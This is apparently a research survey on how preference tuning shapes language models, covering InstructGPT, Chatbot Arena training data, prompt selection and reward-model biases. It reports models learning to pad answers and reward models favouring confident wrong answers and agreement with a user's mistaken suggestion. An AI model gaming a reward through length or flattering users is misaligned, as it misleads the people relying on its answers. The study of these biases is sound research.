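Researchers have run parts of the crossed experiment, usually by changing the training data and keeping the method fixed. The oldest example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on prompts from its customers and contractors and then compared with models trained on public academic datasets. A more recent one uses data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. In both cases the training answers changed along with the prompts, so it is hard to tell how much the prompts contributed. Some newer preference-tuning experiments come closer to changing only the prompts.

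### Prompts and labellers behind InstructGPT

Early customers of GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, did not often send it instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to write the first prompts. Some were tasks the contractors chose themselves, some were instructions with worked examples, and others were based on uses that people had described when applying for access. After a first round of SFT, OpenAI let customers try the resulting models on a web page, and the prompts they typed there became training data for later models. The researchers kept at most 200 prompts per customer. They put all of a customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set, so every test prompt came from a customer whose prompts had not been used in training.

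This split prevents a model from scoring well by memorising one customer's repeated requests, but the test prompts were still very similar in kind to the training prompts. The test customers used the same web page to prompt an earlier InstructGPT model, so they had probably learned what such a model does well.

About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT (about 13,000 prompts), ranked model answers to train the reward model (33,000 prompts) and judged the finished models. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no labels.

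Ouyang and colleagues compared plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few worked examples before the user's prompt, the SFT model, and InstructGPT, the model after preference tuning with PPO. Labellers rated each one higher than the last, and preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time and to GPT-3 with the examples 71 ± 4% of the time. In log-odds these results are 1.73 and 0.90, so on this scale adding examples, without any training, accounted for about half the difference between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Labellers preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

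### Customer prompts against academic tasks

Comparisons with GPT-3 cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the method, because GPT-3 had no fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues therefore used SFT to train two more 175-billion-parameter models, one on FLAN and one on T0, both public collections of language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. Like InstructGPT's SFT model, these models learned by imitation, but from different data and far more of it, about a million examples each.

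On customers' prompts, the labellers preferred the FLAN model to InstructGPT's SFT model 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model to the SFT model 26.8% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call the two models "slightly worse", which seems an understatement for win rates below 30%. After preference tuning, InstructGPT beat the same SFT model 73.4% of the time. In direct comparisons, it beat the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time.

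The estimated effect of replacing the academic data with OpenAI's own ranges from about a quarter of the preference-tuning gain to nearly all of it, depending on which comparisons we use. Measured against the SFT model, the change of data added 0.86 to 1.00 in log-odds, and preference tuning added another 1.02. The direct comparisons suggest a smaller effect for the data. If a single score for each model explained the labellers' choices, InstructGPT should have beaten the FLAN model about 87% of the time, but it won 78%. Subtracting the preference-tuning gain from the direct results leaves only 0.25 to 0.31 for the change of data.

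Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results of FLAN and T0. First, public datasets favour tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, public datasets may not contain a wide enough variety of the requests that real users make.

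Both reasons concern prompts, but the answers also differed. A dataset of film reviews might pair each review with the single word "positive" or "negative", whereas OpenAI's contractors wrote the kind of reply they thought a customer would want. A model trained on one-word labels may well answer too briefly when a customer asks for a story, even if it understands the request. The contractors who wrote the example answers also belonged to the team that judged the models, so the SFT model had learned to imitate its judges' answers. A third model, trained on FLAN's prompts with answers written by the contractors, would have helped to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers.

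Ouyang and colleagues ran two checks that address parts of this problem. They repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, which were generally not written as instructions. The results did not change significantly, although the larger versions of the final model did slightly worse. They also hired labellers who had produced no training data, and who ranked the models similarly. In a related test, reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers outside their training group, compared with 72.4% for those inside it. The gain over GPT-3 therefore doesn't depend on the tastes of a few people. But the new labellers came from the same vendors, the GPT-3 prompts still came from OpenAI's customers, and the checks covered the models from GPT-3 to PPO, not FLAN or T0.

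The evidence on how InstructGPT performed outside its usual prompts is mixed. Training with PPO alone made the model worse than GPT-3 at several academic tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the updates removed much of this loss without making labellers like the model less. But InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although such prompts were rare in its training data. The researchers checked these abilities only through examples, so we know that some transfer occurred but not how much.

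The InstructGPT evaluation contains little information about values. Labellers recorded whether each answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, gave harmful advice, or denigrated a protected group. All of these were too rare on customers' prompts to show significant differences between models. The researchers told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT by a wide margin, probably because few prompts made these aims conflict. Training could change whether a model favours reporting a dishonest colleague with little effect on its win rate on prompts like these.

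### The Chatbot Arena experiment

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site combines the votes into a public ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on data from the site. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models appear in the ranking.

They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, with 1,300 steps of 128 examples each. Data from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covered instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. They tested each model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also tested the models on MMLU,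 a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | ArenaHard win rate | The same in log-odds | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −1.18 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −0.29 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 0.00 | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Against a weaker opponent that the 0% version beat half the time, the same improvement in log-odds would be a relative gain of only 53%.

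All three runs used SFT, so the experiment belongs in the SFT column of the crossed design. It shows that the choice of data can produce a large gain without preference comparisons, but not whether preference tuning on Arena prompts would produce a larger or smaller one.

One possible explanation is that the model had already seen some of the test prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received through the Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut each month's prompts by about 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

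Repetition on this scale can't explain most of the gain. If 9% of the ArenaHard prompts had near-duplicates in the training data, and the model went from losing on all of them to winning on all of them, its win rate would rise by 9 points. The actual rise was 26.4 points. Repetition probably contributed less than 9 points, because ArenaHard contains difficult prompts, which are repeated less often. According to Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, duplicates are largely greetings, favourite trick questions such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", and prompts that one user sends several times in a day.

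The same analysis found that about 75% of each day's prompts were new, meaning that no similar prompt had arrived on an earlier day. Singh and colleagues reported less repetition, but they used a stricter definition of similarity and compared one month with another, while Arena compared each prompt with those from all earlier days. By either measure most prompts are new, so a model has to do well on unfamiliar requests to rank highly.

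### Overfitting or better conversation

Singh and colleagues interpret their result as overfitting, which they define as strong performance on familiar inputs and worse performance on unfamiliar ones. As evidence of worse performance on unfamiliar inputs, they cite MMLU accuracy, which did not improve. But accuracy did not fall steadily with more Arena data either. The 30% model scored lowest, and in an appendix they describe the three scores as very similar.

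MMLU is the wrong test of whether a model has overfitted to Chatbot Arena, because it consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and biology. A model could become much better at drafting letters and explaining recipes for people who have never used the Arena without any change in its MMLU score. Showing overfitting would require conversations from a different group of users and evidence that the gain shrinks or disappears there.

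About three quarters of the gain in log-odds came with the first 30% of Arena data, which also fits a simpler explanation. The original mixture may have contained too little open-ended conversation, and conversations from another service might have filled that gap equally well. A fourth run, such as one with 30% WildChat data, would test this. It would also help account for the effect of removing other data to make room for the Arena data. Because ArenaHard is entirely in English, some of the gain may come from training less on other languages.

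The record of a battle also includes replies from two competing models, some of which may be far stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model. Imitating these replies could improve the content of the smaller model's answers or teach it the length and layout that GPT-4o favours as a judge, but neither would count as prompt adaptation. A cleaner experiment would use one model to write the training answers for both sets of prompts.

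LMArena, which runs the Arena, raised a different objection. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses no human votes, and concludes that the experiment does not support a claim about the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had defended ArenaHard by citing a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's ranking. This correlation is relevant, but it measures how similarly the two rank different models, and doesn't guarantee that both scores will change in the same way when a developer trains one model on Arena data.

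Arena prompts also change in ways that a fixed English test cannot reflect. For example, the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The operators' objection is therefore fair when applied to the ranking, but it does not undermine the ArenaHard result. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps both the 112% figure, which it attributes to ArenaHard, and the claim of overfitting.

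### Changing only the prompts

Preference tuning allows a cleaner comparison than either of these experiments. If the model writes its own answers and a fixed reward model ranks them, researchers can change the prompts without changing the source of the answers or their labels. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, did this with UltraFeedback prompts. They had each model answer every prompt ten times and classed prompts with a low average reward as hard. They then trained with DPO on either the hardest quarter of the prompts or an equal number drawn from the rest, pairing the best and worst of five answers to each prompt.

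The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length. The figures for easier prompts are averages over three random samples.

| Starting model | Before DPO | After hard prompts | After easier prompts | Gain from hard prompts as a share of gain from easier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 96% |

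All three models gained from either set of prompts, and for Llama the choice made almost no difference. Xiao and colleagues suggest that more capable models tolerate hard prompts better, which may be right, but three models of similar size aren't enough to establish it. Earlier preference tuning could also explain why the choice mattered less for Llama than for Tülu, since Meta had used preference rankings in training Llama 3, whereas the Tülu model had received only SFT.

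Even this design does not hold the answers fixed, because a model writes different answers to different prompts. The Tülu model's answers were about 40% longer after training on easier prompts than after training on hard ones. Without the length adjustment, the two win rates differed by 13.3 points instead of 5.3. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) similarly reports that synthetic prompts, which tend to be more complex than human ones and draw longer answers, can cause length to grow out of control during DPO. Changing the prompts can therefore cause format adaptation even when nobody intends it.

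*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives more direct evidence on real users' prompts. It compares prompt sets for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, a subset of WildChat prompts worked better than either UltraFeedback or the broad Tülu 3 mixture. The paper attributes this to UltraFeedback's prompts being too simple and the Tülu mixture containing too many math problems and attempts to provoke harmful answers. It concludes that "chatty" and harder prompts help more.

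This may not contradict Xiao and colleagues' finding that harder prompts helped less, because "hard" has a different meaning in each study. A model may already answer a long, demanding request well, while its answers to a short question about an obscure fact may earn low rewards every time. The training methods also differ, as GRPO keeps generating new answers while the model improves, and Xiao and colleagues built their pairs before training began.

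Some prompts are also more informative than others, regardless of who sends them. If all of a model's answers to a prompt are equally good, the model learns very little from ranking them. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selected the prompts for which preferences between the model's answers varied most, and DPO on these gave better results than DPO on a random half of the data. A set of user prompts might therefore work better than a generic set because it produces clearer comparisons rather than because it resembles the test.

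*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that when its developers varied the share of each subject in their DPO data, adding more code prompts made the model worse on code benchmarks. This result is hard to reconcile with any simple account of prompt adaptation. The developers point out that a prompt's subject does not determine how its chosen and rejected answers differ. Code prompts will do little for a model's programming if the chosen programs are no better than the rejected ones. The developers also limited WildChat to 35% of the mixture, but they made this decision early and explain it only with a joke about having read WildChat prompts for a month.

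Developers' reports confirm that the choice of prompts can matter, but they explain less about why. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) credits a new set of text prompts for reinforcement learning with gains of 4% on Arena-Hard and 7% on AlpacaEval over the previous set. Results also improved by 7% on difficult science questions and 5% on mathematics, so the benefit extended beyond chat. Human graders' overall satisfaction rose by 1.3–2.0%. In *From Real to Synthetic* (2025), DPO on four instruction collections gave win rates of 28.5–33.8% on AlpacaEval and 15.6–24.8% on Arena-Hard. But collections can differ in their answers as well as their prompts, so prompts may not explain the whole spread.

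Researchers comparing training methods have to rule out the possibility that different prompts caused the difference in results. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) introduced a method for generating preference data that protects the privacy of the original data. In the paper's first comparison, the new method used prompts from one public dataset and the older method used prompts from another. The new method still did better when both used the same prompts, so its advantage did not come only from better prompts.

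To separate useful prompts from matching ones, researchers would need to train and test on at least two groups of users. Let $g(a,b)$ be the gain in log-odds, over the same starting model, from training on group $a$'s prompts and testing on group $b$'s. The benefit of matching is

$$\big[g(A,A) - g(B,A)\big] - \big[g(A,B) - g(B,B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the advantage of training on A's prompts when testing on A's users, and the second is that advantage when testing on B's users. If A's prompts are simply more informative, the two advantages are equal and the result is zero. A positive result means each group benefits from training on its own prompts. The Arena experiment cannot provide this figure because it tested only one group's conversations.

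*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open recipe for post-training. For the last stage, its developers considered prompts from the Arena, from HelpSteer3 and from HH-RLHF, an older public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used only the prompts, and one fixed reward model scored the new answers. The reward model had difficulty scoring answers to HelpSteer3 prompts reliably, and training on those prompts weakened scientific reasoning and instruction following. Unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts harmed coding, but a filtered set of 75,815 worked well enough that the developers chose it.

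After training on these HH-RLHF prompts, the model's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The two gains are similar in log-odds, at 0.51 and 0.58. So preference tuning can considerably improve results on Arena users' prompts without training on any prompts from the Arena dataset. The developers monitored reward on Arena-Hard prompts during the run, though, which may have influenced some of their choices. They give no score for a model trained on Arena prompts, so we don't know how much more training on those would have helped.

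## Length, formatting and tone in the preference signal

Preference tuning often makes answers longer, adds lists and headings, and makes the tone more confident, even when developers did not intend this. These traits are usually somewhat more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. The reward model learns to reward them, and optimisation then makes them more frequent, sometimes far more frequent than in the chosen answers. Researchers have measured all of these steps, most thoroughly for length.

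### What separates chosen from rejected answers

Most preference datasets record which answer someone chose but not why. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to guess the reasons in 18,319 short English conversations from Chatbot Arena where the user had picked a winner. They merged similar reasons and kept those that applied to at least 1% of the conversations, which left 21 categories. Most conversations fell under two categories each. Clarity applied to 48% of conversations, thoroughness to 39%, accuracy to 29%, and conciseness and relevance to 15% each. Organisation, which includes the use of lists, applied to only 3%.

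None of the 21 categories is a moral or political position, and none concerns refusals. But the researchers had asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons and, as expected, it rarely gave others. They also report that the categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences, but this figure is the share of GPT-4o's labels that the categories cover, not a measure of how well they predict votes. In a separate check, 50 paid raters selected GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time, but they too were guessing why someone else had voted as they did.

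In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons people prefer one answer to another without specifying the kind of reason in advance. They turned each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network reconstructs its input from a few active features, here about four of 32 for each pair. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers discarded descriptions that did not match the feature on new pairs. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

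The analysis covered seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table groups some of the results by whether a feature mainly concerns presentation or a choice between competing considerations. PRISM contains conversations with 21 models about contentious topics. For Community Alignment, one model, instructed to express diverse values, wrote four answers to each prompt.

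| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Mainly concerns | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | Presentation | +19 | 45% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | Presentation | +7 | 10% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | Both | +9 | 10% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | Both | −14 | 23% |
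| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | Values | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | Values | −14 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | Values, apparently | −34 | 13% |

Preference data therefore carry information about values as well as presentation. On Chatbot Arena, refusing affected votes more than formatting did, but answers differed in formatting nearly three times as often. The value preferences also varied by dataset. Arena visitors voted against refusals, often of toxic requests, while HH-RLHF annotators favoured refusing violent or illegal requests. These preferences may partly cancel if a developer mixes the two datasets. Structured formatting was preferred across datasets, so mixing them reinforces that preference.

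However, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists. A model trained on everyone's pooled choices will still learn to favour lists, even for users who prefer paragraphs.

Annotators probably rejected answers that mentioned sustainability because the mentions were irrelevant, not because they opposed sustainability. About three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the rejected answers often raised sustainability where nobody had asked about it. When one user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, for example, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. A reward model could nevertheless learn to penalise sustainability in general, including when a user asks about environmental policy. Training on judgements about relevance could then change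 the model's values.

A dataset can teach a preference only if the answers in a pair differ in that respect. Prompt writers for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions, but PRISM's answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged at all. Community Alignment's answers had a fairly consistent style and differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. This fits the finding by Bhatia and colleagues that the two answers in standard preference pairs usually take nearly the same position.

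These audits describe correlations, so a feature that predicts votes may not have caused them. The features also leave out part of what annotators respond to. On average, they achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues also removed questions that have correct answers, so we can learn little from their results about how strongly annotators reward competence.

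### From the pairs to the reward model

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced length from the preference data to the tuned model, using three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies with synthetic preferences, in which a model wrote one reply under a prompt for helpful answers and the other under a prompt for unhelpful ones. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then used PPO to tune a 7-billion-parameter SFT model.

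| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The correlations are calculated across eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't arise merely because some questions need longer answers. WebGPT's data had the weakest preference for length, but its reward model had the strongest correlation with length. To find out why, the researchers recorded how confidently each reward model ranked every training pair as training progressed. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, which means the model had hardly learned to tell the two answers apart. When it was confident, it had usually favoured the longer answer, whether or not people had chosen that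 answer. Length was easier to learn than most other reasons for a choice, so a small imbalance in the data had a large effect on the scores.

They then tried to remove the imbalance by dropping pairs until chosen answers were longer by any given amount as often as they were shorter by that amount. On Stack, this nearly eliminated the correlation, which fell to −0.09. PPO with the new reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before tuning, and a model judge preferred them to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted human choices just 52.6% of the time, so it had learned very little once length was no longer informative.

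Other traits show a similar pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used for many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then compared people's choices with a reward model's on pairs in which a language model had exaggerated one trait. On average across five traits, people slightly disliked the exaggerated traits (a correlation of −0.12 between a trait and being preferred), while the reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36).

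Reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of pairs that tested structure, but on more than half of those that tested vagueness or jargon. A learned preference for lists may therefore match what people like fairly well, at least for short questions like those in this test.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models on added pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated trait and the chosen one did not. The average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. But disagreement with people rose slightly for structure and flattery, because the base models had not been overrating either trait and the new pairs pushed them too far against both.

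Reward models learn preferences that involve values in the same way. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 Arena pairs with the strongest contrast between a refusal and unsafe content, swapped the chosen and rejected labels, and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions with four possible answers rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on other questions did not change measurably. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) identified separate features in another reward model for structured, analytical content and for ethical considerations such as privacy. Both were associated with human preference, and the model combines them into a single score.

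### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A reward model can reproduce annotators' choices exactly and still cause a trait to spread much further than in the data. Take the 65.5% preference for structured answers in the Skywork pairs, and suppose structure is the only thing that matters. Under Bradley-Terry, the difference in reward between a structured and an unstructured answer is

$$\log\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

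Annotators chose the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs. Tuning shifts the log-odds of using structure by the log-odds of that preference divided by $\beta$. If the reference model uses structure half the time, the optimal model uses it 65.5% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 78% when $\beta$ is 0.5, and 99.8% when $\beta$ is 0.1. In the last case, nearly every answer would contain a list, although annotators chose the plain answer in about a third of the pairs. Actual training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, and structure competes with other traits, so the real effect should be smaller. Still, a large change in format does not require a strong preference or a faulty reward model.

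Vodrahalli and colleagues observed such changes directly when they used DPO to train two models on a separate subset of the Arena data for each category of reason. Training on pairs that GPT-4o had labelled with conciseness cut answer length by about 60%. Engagement and humour also improved in both models, as judged by another language model. Training on the accuracy subset did not significantly improve accuracy in either model. The researchers suggest that their training method, which updates only a small set of added parameters, suits style better than facts. The subsets also differed in size, and the training settings were the same for all of them, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the pattern in the reward models, where the traits that were easiest to learn had the most influence.

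### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues wanted to know how much of the increase in reward after PPO remained when they compared answers of similar length. They sorted the SFT and PPO models' answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the two models' average rewards within each bucket. The non-length reward gain (NRG) is the weighted average of these differences:

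$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers from both models in bucket $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar r_b$ is a model's average reward in that bucket. Suppose short answers score 0 and long answers score 1 for both models, and PPO raises the share of long answers from 20% to 90%. The average reward rises by 0.7, but the NRG is zero because both models score the same at each length.

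| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The WebGPT figure rests on weak evidence, because standard PPO made answers so much longer that few length buckets contained many answers from both models. The researchers therefore also tuned a model with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. With that model, the non-length share on WebGPT rose to 15.1%. The share on Stack is high partly because the SFT answers were already close to the maximum length, so PPO had little room to raise the reward by making them longer.

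Like other length adjustments, these shares can include useful added content in the length effect. They are also shares of a gain in the reward model's scores, which is not the same as a gain in what people would prefer.

### Rewarding length alone

The researchers' second experiment avoids the problem with the buckets. They repeated PPO with a reward that ignored everything about an answer except its length:

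$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and one half as long or one and a half times as long scores 0.5. In a simpler comparison, the SFT model wrote eight answers to each prompt and the longest was kept. The table gives win rates against ordinary SFT answers, with average length in tokens in brackets. The judge was AlpacaFarm, a set of language model prompts designed to imitate human annotators.

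| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between the two rewards could easily be due to chance. A developer who saw only the learned reward's win rates of 58% or 63% might have concluded that the model had learned human preferences about helpfulness, but rewarding length alone produced similar win rates.

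Training on the length reward must have changed more than the length of the answers, however. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers were longer than the length-trained model's answers, but the judge rated them no better than ordinary SFT answers, so it was not rating on length alone. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding and repetition, which the SFT model would rarely produce, and so pushes the model to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Results on RLCD support this, since removing the penalty made the answers much longer and the advantage disappeared.

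On Stack, selecting the longest answer worked nearly as well as PPO, so extra length alone may account for most of the gain in win rate. But Stack was also the dataset where more than half of the gain in reward came from something other than length. Most of that non-length gain apparently did not affect the judge's choices, so length's share of the reward gain can be a poor guide to its share of the win-rate gain.

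Another result suggests that much of the added length was unnecessary. On WebGPT, the researchers ran PPO with the learned reward rescaled by its recent average and spread. Answers averaged 128 tokens, compared with 230 under standard PPO, and the judge preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time. Rescaling worked less well elsewhere, and on RLCD its win rate against standard PPO was 41%.

The learned rewards were also weak, which made them easier for a simple length rule to match. The WebGPT reward model agreed with held-out human choices only 61.5% of the time, and all the models had about 7 billion parameters and came from an early generation. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that AlpacaFarm may itself favour long answers. They did not compare the two PPO models with each other, and models with equal win rates against SFT may have improved in different ways. The experiment is best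 understood as a warning about what a win rate can establish, and its figures cannot be used to estimate how much of a current model's gain comes from length.

### Newer reward models and training recipes

Developers have since worked to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested one older reward model and four recent ones on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 180 words, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer with about 480 words. The older model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it often scored the long correct answer above the wrong one. Several of the newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to eliminate the preference for length, picked the correct answer less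 often when it was wordy and sometimes favoured a short wrong answer over it.

On general prompts, the absolute correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.10 across the five models. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The figures aren't directly comparable because the prompts and the models that wrote the answers were different, but a change this large probably reflects real progress.

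There has been less progress on tone. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise identical answers. When the correct answer began this way, the reward models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer with a hedge. This matches the HH-RLHF annotators' dislike of uncertainty, and it rewards a tuned model for sounding confident whether or not it is right. The reward models also favoured agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise get right, it rated agreement highest 24% to 63% of the time.

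Fein and colleagues found a subtler preference for the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a group of others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. This preference has no obvious marker, such as a list or a bold heading, so developers can't remove it by counting features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for countable traits, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, when the reward model scores an answer.

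Other researchers have changed how training uses the reward. A common approach subtracts a penalty for each extra token, but a model can then raise its score by writing very little, whatever the quality. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward instead:

$$\hat r(y) = r(y)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the model's current answers to the same prompt and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 1, halving an average-length answer raises its score from 0.45 to 0.60 when its original reward is 0.9, but only from 0.05 to 0.07 when its original reward is 0.1. A poor answer therefore gains little from being short.

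Qwen3-8B tuned with the rescaled reward matched the reward gains of ordinary GRPO with much shorter answers. Its answers grew moderately longer at first, and training then limited their length as the model improved. Large reward gains therefore don't require answers as long as those that ordinary training produces. The gains may still depend on layout or tone, which the rescaling doesn't control, and removing one trait can shift the pressure to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), for instance, a length penalty shortened the answers but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

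Some recipes limit length, but answers still get longer. Lambert notes in *Beyond "Just Style"* that the Tülu 3 model was trained with a length-controlled version of DPO, yet its answer still grew from four paragraphs into a long structured list. He doesn't consider longer answers a failure in themselves. Starling Beta, a chat model from 2024, gave longer answers after preference tuning and rose ten places in Chatbot Arena's ranking, which uses human votes. Lambert argues that style is part of what makes information useful, and that people who judge answers quickly may find longer ones more thorough or trustworthy. These are different explanations for the same vote, because an answer can seem more thorough to a hurried reader without containing anything more that the reader needs.

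## Adjusting evaluations for length and style

Preference tuning tends to make answers longer and more heavily formatted, and leaderboards can adjust for this without retraining any models. In 2024, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, both adopted a regression that estimates how a judge's choices vary with differences in length or formatting. The regression is then used to predict the result if the two answers had the same length or formatting.

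### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 fixed instructions that resemble what users typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca, an early chat model. The tested model and a baseline model answer each instruction, and a GPT-4 judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The plain win rate, which is the average of these probabilities, was easy to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

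Their correction starts with a logistic model of the judge's choice between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\!\big(\Delta_x / s\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

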